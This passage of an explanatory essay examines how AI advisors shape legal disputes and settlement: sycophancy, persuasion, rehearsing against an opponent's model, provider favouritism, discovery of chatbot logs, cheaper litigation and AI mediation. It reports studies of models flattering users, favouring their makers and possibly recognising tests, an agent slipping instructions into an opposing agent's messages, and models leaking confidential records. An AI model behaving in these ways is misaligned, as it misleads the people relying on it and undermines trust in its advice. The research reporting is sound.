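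| GPT-5.1 | 61% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning version | 69% | 24% | 74% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% |

Reversing the order of the arguments changed GPT-5 nano's decision more often than not, so it was probably unable to distinguish strong arguments from weak ones. This is probably why it seems hard to persuade when judged only by how often the stronger advocate won.

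A plaintiff who uploads the defendant's letter without writing a reply gives the advisor an argument for one side only. The advisor's response can then depend heavily on the conversation so far. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its answer 11 percent of the time when it read the opposing argument in a new conversation, but 55 percent of the time when the conversation already contained its first answer and the user then made the opposing argument. Suttle and Lillis attribute this increase to sycophancy. GPT-5.1 changed its answer less often in the second case, with the rate falling from 17 to 11 percent.

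Sycophancy could therefore help the opponent if a model treats the opponent's pasted letter as the user's own opinion. Suttle and Lillis did not test arguments that the user had labelled as the other side's, and a label might well reduce the effect.

Some of this influence is reasonable, since a good argument should change a reader's mind. The researchers also chose cases in which either answer was defensible, and clear cases leave less room for persuasion. They told Scottish Legal News (*Study*) that AI decision-makers could give an advantage to parties with better lawyers or more sophisticated AI tools. The same concern applies to private advisors, because the party with the better model can use it to write the letter that the other party's model reads.

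Rehearsal makes this kind of influence more precise. Suppose the lowest offer that the plaintiff's advisor will endorse varies with wording, with a standard deviation of $3,000. A defendant who tests ten drafts and sends the best one would lower that minimum by about $4,600 on average. The defendant would need to run each draft several times, because a single good result might be due to chance.

### Aggression and impasse

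Always offering the least that the other side's advisor will endorse is an aggressive way to bargain, and it can backfire. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran a tournament in which 253 people wrote instructions for AI negotiators. Every negotiator used the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so any advantage came from the instructions. The AI negotiators bargained over the price of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer, in about 120,000 negotiations.

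Agents instructed to be warmer reached deals more often but claimed less for themselves when they did. Agents instructed to be more dominant claimed more when they reached a deal, but the two sides gained less in total. Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* reports that in the later published version, which covered more than 180,000 negotiations, aggressive agents were more likely to cause an impasse. In the 2025 version, dominance had no significant effect on the chance of a deal, so coldness may prevent more deals than firmness does.

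The agent that claimed the most for itself slipped instructions for the other side's agent into its messages, and the other agents rated it in the bottom 4 percent. The overall winner prepared carefully before each negotiation and didn't reveal its plan to the other side. It reached a deal in 81 percent of its negotiations and still claimed more for itself than about 93 percent of the other agents.

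Aggression can be worthwhile in a single lawsuit even if it often fails. The $42,000 offer is worth making even if the plaintiff has a 40% chance of refusing it. Jared Curhan, one of the tournament's organisers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives. A dismissed worker who needs money this month may have to keep talking to an employer who behaves badly.

### The provider's position

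If both sides use the same company's chatbot, the company may hold each side's confidential documents and the lowest or highest settlement each would accept. A system built to hold both sides' secrets would need rules about what it may reveal, but two private accounts are covered only by the company's ordinary privacy terms. A deliberate leak seems unlikely, because a company that passed one customer's secrets to another would risk losing both customers, but neither side can check whether a leak has happened.

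An AI company can receive both sides' documents even if only one side is its customer. Tillman gave Codex, an OpenAI program that can work with files on a computer, access to a folder containing Airbnb's confidential marketing data and settlement agreements. Tillman argued this was not an upload because the files stayed on a local hard drive. On December 2, 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that giving the program access counted as submitting the files to an AI tool. The judge barred Tillman from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material but refused to ban AI from the whole case. Robinson notes that Tillman could delete the local files but could not certify what OpenAI had kept.

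Other courts have set different limits. *Morgan v. V2X Decision Marks Signals a Turning Point* (Smith, 2026) describes a ruling that let parties upload confidential data only if their contract with the provider banned the provider from training on it. *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* (Smith, 2026) describes a case in which the court barred open AI tools for all material that the parties had exchanged. Such orders protect secrets, but they can keep an advisor from reading the documents that would correct its client's one-sided account.

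The provider can also have its own interest in a dispute. Someone suing OpenAI, for example, would have good reason not to ask ChatGPT what the claim is worth. Victims of a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, have sued OpenAI and its chief executive, as have their families and the government of British Columbia. Owen (2026) reports in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* that the defendants fought to keep the shooter's chats secret and lost.

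In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) tested whether models favour their makers. They used 25 prompts to ask 21 models from seven companies about 206 negative news stories involving those companies. Other AI models then scored how favourable each answer was. Finke and Casper compared how each company's models treated their own maker and the other companies, after adjusting for differences between the stories. On their scale, 0 means no favouritism and 1 means the maximum possible.

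| Maker | Favouritism towards the maker |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek | 0.08 |
| Anthropic | 0.05 |
| OpenAI | 0.04 |
| Alibaba, Meta and Google | No significant effect |

The newest model was the least partial at each of the four companies whose models showed an effect, but Finke and Casper warn that newer models may just be better at recognising a test. The scores measure how a model discusses bad news, so a score of 0.04 does not mean ChatGPT would lower a plaintiff's chance against OpenAI by 4 points. They also don't show whether a model favours its maker's customers or investors, which would matter in many more disputes.

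### Can the other side read the conversations?

A plaintiff who asked a chatbot whether $42,000 would be enough has written down the figure the defendant wants to know. A defendant who can obtain that conversation does not need to rehearse. Baker Donelson's *The Rise of AI Assisted Pro Se Employment Litigation* advises employers to consider seeking plaintiffs' prompts and the AI's answers, which may reveal gaps between what a plaintiff alleges and actually understands.

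American courts disagree about whether an opponent can obtain a party's conversations with an AI advisor. The disagreement involves attorney-client privilege, which covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer, and the work-product doctrine, which covers material that someone prepares for a lawsuit. Winthrop & Weinstine's *The Landscape Has Shifted — And Split* describes how two federal courts reached opposite results in February 2026.

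In United States v. Heppner, a New York judge ruled that neither protection covered a criminal defendant's conversations with Claude. The defendant had used Claude to prepare documents on possible defences and later shared them with a lawyer. According to Perkins Coie's *Heppner and Gilbarco*, the judge reasoned that Claude was not a lawyer and that its privacy policy allowed the provider to share what users typed. The documents were not work product because no lawyer had asked for them. According to JD Supra, advice from the defendant's own lawyers also lost its protection once the defendant gave it to Claude.

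In Warner v. Gilbarco, a Michigan judge refused to make a plaintiff without a lawyer hand over material prepared with ChatGPT. The judge called AI platforms "tools, not persons", according to the law firm Blank Rome. On this reasoning, using software does not disclose material to an adversary, so it does not waive work-product protection. The ruling did not address attorney-client privilege.

According to National Law Review, Heppner depended on the consumer privacy terms and the absence of a lawyer's direction, and a case without either of them could come out differently. The absence of a lawyer's direction cannot explain why the two courts disagreed, because the Michigan plaintiff had none either. Someone without a lawyer who consults a chatbot may therefore have better protection than someone who does so without telling their lawyer. Neither ruling covers a client who uses a business account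 on a lawyer's instructions, which is probably the safest arrangement.

The disagreement continued after February. In June, Gil's *התייעצתם עם AI לפני שפניתם לעו"ד. תצטרכו לחשוף את השיחה?* (2026) reported that a Texas court had protected a party's consultation with ChatGPT in a commercial dispute. By contrast, Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a case in which an expert witness's team used AI to choose which documents the expert would read, and the judge held that the team's prompts were part of the basis for the expert's opinion. A litigant in the United States cannot safely assume that an AI conversation about settlement will stay private, at least on a consumer account.

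### Defences

Keeping the plaintiff's files and instructions private makes rehearsal less accurate, which makes exploitation much less profitable but doesn't fully protect the plaintiff. Suppose a copy indicates that the lowest offer the plaintiff's advisor will endorse is $42,000, but the true figure varies around that with a standard deviation of $5,000. If the defendant can make only one offer, the best one is now about $46,000. The plaintiff accepts it 79 percent of the time, and otherwise the case goes to trial. On average the defendant pays about $49,000, just $1,000 less than by settling at $50,000. The plaintiff ends up with about $44,700, and most of that loss goes to the costs of the extra trials rather than to the defendant.

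Consulting models from different companies also helps. If one model recommends accepting $42,000 and another recommends holding out for $47,000, a plaintiff who follows the second won't settle for $42,000. The benefit is smaller if the models make similar errors. Finke and Casper suggest that journalists and researchers use more than one company's models, and the same precaution makes sense for a litigant whose opponent has ties to an AI company.

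A human reviewer may notice what a model misses. Suttle and Lillis had two law graduates compare 180 pairs of arguments. The AI judges consistently found GPT-4o the least persuasive advocate, but neither graduate ranked it last, so the models were probably responding to something the graduates did not value. However, the graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of the pairs. A lawyer who knows what similar claims usually settle for would be a better check than one who only judges how convincing the letter is.

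The plaintiff can do the same. By posing as the defendant, the plaintiff might learn that the defendant's advisor would endorse paying $58,000. The defendant then offers $42,000 and the plaintiff demands $58,000, each knowing that the other would rather concede than go to trial. Each has a reason to wait for the other to concede, and if neither does, they spend $20,000 on a trial that both wanted to avoid. They could agree on $50,000, but knowing each other's limits does not make either of them concede first.

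One side is often better than the other at exploiting a known advisor. An insurer with hundreds of similar claims, for example, can check its rehearsals against how real claimants respond.

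## Cheaper litigation and the number of disputes

AI can also make settlement harder without changing either side's forecast. Writing a claim or a reply used to take a lawyer's time or many hours of a litigant's own, but a chatbot can now do much of the work in minutes. This makes a trial cheaper, so the two sides save less by settling. The economist Henry Thompson argues in *AI and the law* (2024) that this weakens the incentive to settle.

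### Less to save by settling

When both sides of the $100,000 case put the plaintiff's chance of winning at 0.5 and a trial costs each side $10,000, the settlement range runs from $40,000 to $60,000. If a trial costs each side $3,000 instead, the range shrinks to between $47,000 and $53,000. The largest gap between the two sides' forecasts that still allows a deal falls from 0.20 to 0.06.

When litigation is cheaper, two people with the same forecast still have a settlement range, but they are more likely to miss it. A plaintiff who considers $55,000 fair and will not take less could settle with a defendant willing to pay up to $60,000, but not with one who would pay at most $53,000.

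Private information also prevents more settlements when trials are cheaper. In Shavell's example with three kinds of defendant, the plaintiff's best demand was $60,000, and 30 percent of cases went to trial. If trial costs fall to $3,000 a side, the best demand becomes $103,000. Only the 10 percent of defendants who are certain to lose will pay that, so 90 percent of cases go to trial. The change would be more gradual in practice, because defendants vary more than this and a plaintiff can follow a refused demand with a lower one. But plaintiffs generally have more reason to demand a lot when a refusal costs them little.

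The small model of shared error and client-side bias shows how cheaper trials interact with AI forecasts. The table gives the share of disputes that end in impasse, with σ still at 0.15.

| | $10,000 a side | $3,000 a side |
|---|---|---|
| No bias, unrelated errors | 17% | 39% |
| No bias, similar errors (ρ = 0.8) | 2% | 26% |
| Combined bias of 0.10, unrelated errors | 32% | 57% |
| Combined bias of 0.10, similar errors (ρ = 0.8) | 15% | 66% |

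If AI made two unbiased advisors' errors more alike but also cut trial costs to $3,000 a side, impasses would rise from 17 to 26 percent of disputes. The two sides together would still spend less on trials, about $1,600 per dispute instead of $3,500. But the court would hold about 50 percent more trials, and the parties don't pay for most of a judge's time.

AI may also lower one side's costs while raising the other's. Suppose the plaintiff spends only $3,000 but sends so many documents that the defendant's lawyers charge $15,000 to deal with them. Joint costs are then $18,000, so a deal is almost as easy to reach as before, but the midpoint of the settlement range rises from $50,000 to $56,000.

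### Claims that become worth bringing

Some claims are worth filing only when litigation is cheap. If a trial would cost the plaintiff $10,000, a plaintiff with a $100,000 claim needs more than a 10 percent chance of winning to gain from it on average. If the trial would cost $3,000, anything above 3 percent is enough. A defendant could ignore a plaintiff with a 5 percent chance at the higher cost, but at the lower cost the threat to sue is credible and the midpoint settlement is $5,000.

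The same fall in costs helps people with small but strong claims. A worker with an 80 percent chance of recovering $5,000 in unpaid wages would lose money by spending $10,000 on a trial, so the employer has no financial reason to pay. If a trial costs each side $3,000, the worker and employer can settle at $4,000, the claim's average value. An increase in filings could come from either kind of claim.

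### More claims in Britain's employment tribunals

Cheap drafting is likely to matter in British employment tribunals, because they charge no fee and rarely make the loser pay the winner's costs. According to the UK government's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026), they received 50,000 single claims, which are brought by people suing individually, in the year to March 2026. That was 39 percent more than the year before, and the backlog of single claims grew by 55 percent to 64,000. Group claims, which usually involve many workers and one employer, fell by 40 percent, enough to reduce the total number of claims. Group claims vary a lot from year to year, so single claims are the better guide to what individuals are doing. In the *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* for April to June, single claims were 28 percent higher than a year earlier but slightly lower than in the previous quarter.

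Applications for interim relief have grown much faster. Interim relief is an emergency order that keeps a dismissed worker employed, or at least on full pay, until the tribunal hears the case. Employment Tribunals' *Applications for interim relief* (2026), guidance from the two tribunal presidents, estimates that there used to be perhaps 20 applications a year across Great Britain. Most offices now receive about 20 a month, and the presidents write that the applications often show signs of AI use. Most applications fail, because the worker must show that they are close to certain to win at the full hearing.

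Tribunals have to hear applications for interim relief quickly and often postpone other people's hearings to make room. These applications can also bypass a step designed to produce settlements. Workers normally have to contact Acas, the state conciliation service, before they sue for unfair dismissal, but a valid application for interim relief removes that requirement.

The size of the increase is uncertain. Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims* describes it as more than 100-fold, which would be right if about nine offices each received 20 applications a month, but the presidents give no total. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Interim relief* reports that published decisions on such applications have only roughly trebled since 2023, although that count excludes cases that settled before a decision.

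Judges also see inflated schedules of loss, the documents in which claimants set out how much money they want. In the *Minutes of the National User Group meeting* (2025), Barry Clarke, president of the tribunals in England and Wales, calls these "a possible consequence" of unrepresented people drafting with AI. Scottish Legal News quotes other minutes that describe AI as the "likely" cause. Flattering advice could be one reason for such demands, which make settlement harder if the claimant believes them.

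### What else could explain the rise

Clarke said that AI use is usually obvious, "at least at the moment", but judges may notice clumsy uses of AI and miss a short, accurate claim that a chatbot helped to write. Much of the other testimony comes from law firms that advise employers. But didlaw's *The latest news from the National Employment Tribunal User Group* (2026), from a firm that represents employees, also warns people against overcomplicated claims, whether or not they use AI.

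New employment law explains little of the increase so far. The Employment Rights Act 2025 will let people claim unfair dismissal after six months in a job instead of two years, but only from January 2027, as the journalist Sian Harrison notes in the Law Society Gazette. Publicity about the Act may have encouraged some people to claim earlier. Herrington Carmichael's *Employment Tribunals Under Strain* (2026) points to wider awareness of workplace rights, especially those of disabled people.

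A shortage of judges can explain why cases take longer, but not why more people file them. A recruitment round for 36 full-time judges in England and Wales filled only 25.5 posts, and tribunals closed 12 percent fewer single claims in the year to March. The share of claims that are complex, such as those about discrimination or whistleblowing, has doubled to 60 percent over the past 10 to 15 years, and much of that period came before chatbots. Danielle Parsons, an employment lawyer, told Scottish Legal News that delays began before AI was widely used. She also said AI can help workers who cannot afford a lawyer when legal aid is limited.

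The backlog may itself be causing some applications for interim relief. According to didlaw, a worker in south London who needs a five-day hearing will probably wait until 2029. An order for continued pay is worth much more if it lasts three years instead of six months, so workers have more reason to apply even if their chances are poor.

Long delays can also push people to settle. Suppose both sides expect an average award of $50,000 in three years. The worker needs money and values $120 a year from now the same as $100 today. For the employer, $105 a year from now is worth $100 today. If each would spend $3,000 on the case now, the worker would accept about $26,000 today and the employer would pay about $46,000. That range is about as wide as when each side's trial cost $10,000, but its midpoint is only $36,000. If AI adds claims faster than tribunals can hear them, the resulting delay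 could restore much of the incentive to settle, at the worker's expense.

There is little sign yet that a smaller share of British cases is settling. Employment Tribunals (Scotland) (2026) published minutes in which Acas reported resolving 78 percent of tribunal cases, up from 76 percent in 2024, even though the number of cases had risen by 11 percent. Those figures are from 2025, before much of the recent growth, and the minutes don't separate settlements from other resolutions.

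Official data do not currently show whether the new claims come from people without lawyers, because the government has suspended its figures on representation while it moves cases to a new computer system.

### Suing without a lawyer in the United States

American courts record who has a lawyer. New England Biz Law Update's *AI fuels rise in pro se employment lawsuits, report finds* describes data from the legal analytics company Lex Machina. People without lawyers filed over 16 percent of federal employment suits in 2025, up from under 10 percent in 2021. Their cases settle much less often than those of people with lawyers, and when courts decide the merits, they lose more than 40 times for every win. The ratio was similar over the previous five years, so it is not evidence that AI has made their cases weaker.

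*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examined more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. The share involving someone without a lawyer was roughly 11 percent for about two decades, then reached 16.8 percent in the 2025 fiscal year. Almost all of the increase came from plaintiffs, and the number of cases in which everyone had a lawyer did not fall. This suggests that most of the new cases would not otherwise have reached court, although some people may have dropped their lawyers while others hired one.

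AI is probably a large part of the explanation for the rise. The increase was concentrated in simpler kinds of cases, such as civil rights and consumer credit, and almost absent from areas such as patents. Filings exceeded their pre-AI peak in all but six states. Using software that detects AI-written text, Shah and Levy flagged only one of 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, 1 percent of a sample from 2023 and 18 percent of a sample from early 2026. Shah and Levy make no causal claim, because everyone gained access to chatbots at once and there is no comparison group. However, a local policy or a change in legal aid would be unlikely to produce all of these patterns.

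The evidence that AI reduces settlement is much weaker. Among cases that involved someone without a lawyer and ended within 180 days, the share that settled rose from about 20 percent before AI to 23 percent afterwards. Slower cases could differ, and the kinds of people who sue may have changed. But if cheaper litigation had already made settlement much harder, this share would probably have fallen.

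One reason it has not may be that people use cheaper drafting to write more. The average number of entries in the court record during the first 180 days rose from 16.9 to 23.3 in cases involving someone without a lawyer, and from 18.2 to 22.5 in cases where both sides had lawyers. If AI cut the cost of each document by 70 percent and a plaintiff filed 38 percent more of them, their costs would fall from $10,000 to about $4,100 instead of $3,000. Reading and answering the other side's extra documents would reduce the saving further.

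### Who gains from easier access

*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) analysed complaints that people without lawyers had filed in two large categories of federal case. Complaints with signs of AI drafting contained more legal citations, but courts dismissed 61.1 percent of them, compared with 53.6 percent of the others. Win rates did not differ significantly. The comparison includes only cases that have ended, so it overweights quick dismissals. It also cannot show whether AI made the complaints worse or encouraged people with weaker cases to sue.

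Cohen-Sasson distinguishes access to drafting from access to a remedy. Levy told MLex, in *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, that it is unclear whether people are getting more justice in substance. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* is more hopeful, reading Shah and Levy's paper as a hint that AI may be helping people reach court without a lawyer.

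Win rates understate what these plaintiffs gain, because far more of them settle than win. In Shah and Levy's data, quick settlements rose from roughly 390 a quarter to over 900. More people without lawyers are therefore settling, but nobody knows how much of the settlement money goes to valid claims that were once too expensive to bring and how much is paid to end weak ones. Having experts judge the merits of a sample of settled cases would help answer this.

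Cohen-Sasson points out that being heard can also matter to people who lose. Complaints with signs of AI drafting were more likely to come from people who had not appeared in the data before (79.4 percent compared with 70.2 percent), so a few habitual litigants cannot account for most of them. But the poorest may not benefit most, since the share of self-represented plaintiffs who received a fee waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent after chatbots became available.

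Judges disagree about whether AI makes filings easier to follow. The British presidents do not object to AI in principle but find that submissions written with it are often too long and miss the main points. Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, often finds arguments clearer when AI has helped to write them, according to The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts are scrambling*. A clear complaint could help a case settle because it shows the defendant what the plaintiff alleges and how strong the evidence is.

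### Contracts that prevent disputes

AI may also stop some disputes from arising. In Thompson's example, Quincy is buying a used van from Genevieve. A detailed contract could specify who pays if the battery dies within 30 days, but a lawyer's time makes each extra clause expensive. If AI makes drafting cheaper, the two can agree on more of these questions in advance. But if AI also makes lawsuits cheaper, they have less reason to do so.

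Thompson expects fewer lawsuits over large construction projects, where almost any gap in the contract can be expensive, and more over mass-produced consumer goods. Lawsuits over accidents between strangers should also increase, because no contract could have prevented those disputes. These predictions come from a model that assumes the two effects are about equally large, and Thompson does not test them with data.

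Better contracts would probably prevent only some employment claims. In early 2026, unfair dismissal made up 23 percent of complaints in the tribunal data and disability discrimination 16 percent. Both rest on rights that Parliament created, so a clearer contract would not remove these complaints. Another 13 percent concerned deductions from pay, and a clause stating exactly what the employer may deduct could prevent some of those disagreements.

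## One neutral system for both sides

Once a dispute has started, the two sides could share one AI system instead of consulting separate ones. It can read both sides' accounts, including evidence that one side would have left out, such as an email that damages the plaintiff's case. It has no single client to please, and each side knows that the other has seen the same forecast.

In the small model of shared error and client-side bias, a single forecast for both sides means that the combined bias B is 0 and the correlation ρ is 1. If both sides adopt it, their estimates no longer differ, but the shared error remains. With σ at 0.15, the typical pricing error in the $100,000 case is $15,000, compared with $10,600 for two unbiased advisors whose errors are unrelated. But a fuller file should make the forecast more accurate, and if σ fell to 0.10, the typical error would be $10,000.

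A neutral system can still flatter people, especially if it talks to each side alone. Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, built a mediator from GPT-4o to prepare people for a negotiation with two roommates over chores, guests and quiet hours. It talked privately with 20 students, while professional mediators talked with 18 others. The AI affirmed what the student had said in 36.6 percent of its messages, compared with 18.9 percent for the human mediators. Afterwards, students who had talked to the AI rated the disputed issues 0.20 points more important than before on a five-point scale, while those who had talked to a human mediator rated them 0.36 points less important.

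Bergen and Kraus then told the AI to challenge vague answers and ask about backup plans. They also tightened the rules that a second copy of the model used to screen the AI's messages. The rate of affirmation fell to 16.8 percent with 22 new students. The roommates were fictional and nobody went on to negotiate, so it is unclear whether less flattery would have led to more agreements.

### Improving a deal that both sides have accepted

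*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) reports a Stanford experiment in which 344 people negotiated in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In each pair, one person played a geography teacher who had bought the domain by mistake, and the other played a small business owner who wanted it. They bargained by text chat over the price and any other terms.

For some randomly chosen pairs, the first agreement was final. For the rest, GPT-4.1 interviewed each person in confidence for three minutes. It had read the agreement and the negotiation but not the private instructions describing each person's situation, so it relied on what people chose to tell it. It used both interviews to write a revised agreement, which replaced the original only if both people accepted it.

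Both participants accepted the revision in 65 of 75 pairs (87 percent). The revision left the price unchanged in 73 pairs and mostly added practical terms, such as when the buyer would pay and who would cover the transfer fees. Only 16 percent of these pairs had included anything besides the price in their first agreement. Participants who were offered a revision rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those who were not.

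The acceptance rate does not show how much better the new deals were. Participants had read that the system would look for "win-win" improvements, and the comparison group had no interview. Yang and Nyarko acknowledge that this framing, or the attention participants received in the interview, could explain part of the difference in satisfaction. They also cite an older study of software for improving finished deals, in which only 21 of 163 pairs with room for improvement ended up with a better deal. The two success rates are not comparable, because the older study scored the outcomes while Yang and Nyarko counted acceptances. The older rate may also be lower because that software made people reopen the negotiation themselves.

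People can be franker once they have fixed the price. Suppose the buyer urgently needs the domain for a product launch. If the seller learns this during the negotiation, they could demand more. After the price is fixed, the buyer can reveal the urgency safely, because nothing changes without the buyer's consent, and the seller may also want a quick sale. Yang and Nyarko cite an auction experiment in which suppliers knew which project location the buyer preferred, but revealing it early could lower the price they received. Suppliers recommended that location 42 percent of the time before the auction, while winning suppliers recommended it 94 percent of the time afterwards.

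People in an unresolved lawsuit do not have this protection. A driver who admits to speeding weakens their position on the settlement amount, which is still open, and if the talks fail they face a trial instead of keeping an existing deal. The domain sale also involved no verdict, and pairs who failed to reach a first agreement never used the AI, so we can learn little from this experiment about how to end an impasse.

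It is more relevant to people who have already agreed on the money. An employer and a dismissed worker who have settled on $20,000 could each tell a neutral system what else they want. The system might find that the employer wants to pay in two instalments and that the worker wants the record to show a resignation. This would not help a worker who refuses to discuss any sum until the employer apologises.

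### An AI mediator in an angry dispute

*AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026) tested mediation between two sides who had not agreed on anything. A buyer had ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew and believed the seller had sent the wrong one. The seller said the buyer had misread the listing. Each had posted a bad review of the other, and they could bargain over a refund, the reviews and apologies.

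In all 164 disputes, a person played the seller and GPT-4o played the buyer. Some pairs had an AI mediator based on GPT-5, some had a human mediator recruited online with no required training, and some had no mediator. The mediators could see what each side cared about most. After eight messages, either side could propose a final deal or walk away. Walking away meant the seller had no chance of a bonus.

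| Mediator | Disputes | Ended in impasse |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 55 | 47.3% |
| None | 59 | 54.2% |
| Human novice | 50 | 58.0% |

These differences could easily be due to chance. Compared with no mediator, the results are consistent with AI mediation doing anything from cutting the impasse rate by about 25 percentage points to raising it by about 11. A study would need about 800 disputes in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 7 points.

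The AI suggested a trade, such as a refund in return for a changed review, at 38 percent of its opportunities, compared with 7 percent for the novice human mediators. Sellers' messages also expressed less anger, fear and sadness after the AI intervened, while the human mediators had no significant effect. Another AI model rated these emotions, and its ratings of anger agreed only moderately with people's. When the two sides had very different priorities, the AI seemed to help them find better deals than the human mediators did, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

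Trained mediators might have done much better than these novices, and a human buyer might have reacted differently from GPT-4o. The two sides had no court case to fall back on, and the mediator made no forecast, so the experiment did not test disagreement over who would win in court. It is evidence about calming people and finding trades, which may help when terms seem unfair.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) had AI play every role in simulations of 330 real Chinese civil disputes (*Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*). Legal experts compared the simulations of 20 disputes with human versions and rated them equal on most aspects. This suggests the simulations look realistic, but simulated disputants may accept offers that angry people would refuse.

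### Would people tell a mediator the truth?

A mediator who meets each side in private may still not learn what that side is hiding from its opponent. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, argue that the reasons for lying to an opponent are also reasons for lying to a mediator. Their example involves two countries close to war, but the same numbers work for the $100,000 lawsuit.

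Both sides put the plaintiff's chance of winning $100,000 at 0.5. A trial would cost the plaintiff $10,000 and the defendant either $10,000 or $50,000. Only the defendant knows which, and the plaintiff considers the two equally likely. A defendant with low costs would pay up to $60,000 to settle, and one with high costs would pay up to $100,000. If the plaintiff demands $60,000, every defendant pays. If the plaintiff demands $100,000, half pay and the rest go to trial, where the plaintiff can expect $40,000 after costs. The higher demand yields $70,000 on average, so the plaintiff chooses it and half of the cases go to trial.

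Now suppose a mediator asks about the defendant's costs. If the mediator passes on the answer and the plaintiff believes it, a defendant with high costs can save $40,000 by claiming they are low. The plaintiff therefore has no reason to believe the answer. If the mediator never uses the answer, the defendant has no reason to lie, but the plaintiff makes the same demand as before.

Fey and Ramsay prove that no mediator can avoid this problem if everything it knows about the secret comes from the two sides and either side can refuse to settle. They also reanalysed data on disputes between countries and found that mediators who had no outside source and only passed on information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended.

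This is a serious objection to using AI to extract secrets, but a weaker objection to giving both sides a forecast. The proof assumes that both sides reason correctly from what they know. If self-serving bias is preventing a settlement, a forecast based on past judgments can help without anyone revealing a secret.

The result also depends on what is being kept secret. *Mediating Conflict in the Lab* (Casella, Friedman and Perez Archila, 2020) notes that it applies when the secret is a side's own costs of conflict. If the secret is instead the strength of a side's case, which affects what both sides would get at trial, a mediator can in theory produce more agreements by hiding part of what it has learned.

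Casella and colleagues tested this with 144 people, mostly students. Pairs of players had to divide 100 points, and each player was secretly strong or weak. If they failed to agree, only 70 points remained. A strong player facing a weak one took them all, and two equal players got 35 each. Each player told a computer mediator whether they were strong or weak, and it recommended a division using a rule everyone could see.

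In one version, half of the players were strong. When both players claimed to be strong, the computer refused to mediate half the time, which made bluffing risky. It also sometimes recommended an even split between a strong player and a weak one, so a strong player who was offered 50 points could not tell whether their opponent was strong or weak.

Weak players admitted their weakness to the computer 57 percent of the time, compared with 31 percent when they wrote directly to their opponent. But pairs did not agree more often, partly because the rule works as intended only if everyone is honest. When everyone is honest, a strong player offered 50 points can also expect exactly 50 from fighting. If even a few weak players claim to be strong, fighting is worth more than 50 and strong players should refuse the offer. A promise of confidentiality can therefore make people more honest without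 producing more settlements.

Gottardi and Mezzetti's *Shuttle Diplomacy* (2024) offers a more hopeful model, in which people do not fully know at first what a settlement would be worth to them. The mediator meets each side privately several times, helping them work this out while proposing terms. The paper shows that this procedure can always reach an efficient settlement, while a single round of mediation cannot. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes people already know their own valuations. The model probably fits separating parents better than insurers. AI could make the repeated meetings cheap.

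### Serving two people whose interests conflict

*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) discusses AI agents that represent one person, such as an agent that disputes bills by phone. These agents have to stay loyal to their client even when the other party flatters or pressures them. A neutral system cannot be loyal in this way, because any gain for one side on the price is an equal loss for the other.

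Suppose a dismissed worker claims unpaid wages but overlooks a valid claim for holiday pay. The worker's own advisor should point out the missing claim. If a neutral system points it out, the employer loses money, but if it doesn't, the worker may sign away the claim.

Yang and Nyarko call their system an "information fiduciary", legal scholars' term for someone who must not use confidences against the person who shared them. They describe a debate over whether companies can take on such a duty. Khan and Pozen object that loyalty to users would conflict with a company's duty to its shareholders. Tuch replies that the law already governs many people who owe duties to more than one party. Yang and Nyarko add that the conflict is weaker when a system serves two people in a single transaction and does not make money from their information.

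These replies mostly concern the company's own interests, which can matter a great deal if it has a stake in the dispute, but they leave open what the system should do about the holiday pay. It is more realistic to give the system a narrower duty to follow rules that both sides have accepted and to keep each side's secrets. Each side could also ask a private advisor to check a deal before signing it, which would give the worker another chance to learn about the missing claim.

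Keeping secrets is itself difficult for current models. *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models serving several users at once in simulated workplaces. In one test, the model had to share confidential records with authorised users and refuse everyone else, including people who lied about their authority. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 out of 100 for privacy in the first round but 91.1 by the tenth. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for helping authorised users. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, did well on both, scoring 98.1 for privacy and 92.9 for helping authorised users.

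A workplace with clear rules about access is not much like a lawsuit, but a single leak of the lowest settlement a plaintiff would accept could cost them thousands of dollars. The two sides can avoid this risk by entering their limits into a simple program that only compares them. The language model then needs to see only documents that both sides are willing to share.

### Agreeing before anyone sees a forecast

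Both sides might accept a forecast if they agree on the model, the file it will read and the exact question before either sees an answer, and then run the model together. Nobody seems to have tested this whole procedure, but experiments support several of its parts.

The order matters because a person who dislikes a forecast has a motive to find fault with the model or the documents. Before the forecast is made, neither side knows whom it will favour, so both have more reason to choose a model and documents that are likely to produce an accurate one. The procedure also stops either side from asking repeatedly and showing only the most favourable answer.

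Overconfident people may be surprisingly willing to use a neutral system. *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, a Scientific American blog post by Garth Sundem, reports Loewenstein's advice to use self-serving bias rather than try to remove it. People who are sure they are right expect a neutral third party to agree with them, so both sides readily accept arbitration.

An arbitrator's decision usually binds both sides, but a disappointed party can ignore a forecast. The two sides could agree in advance to keep their opening offers within the forecast range. A stronger commitment would make the forecast harder to ignore, but any error in it would do more harm.

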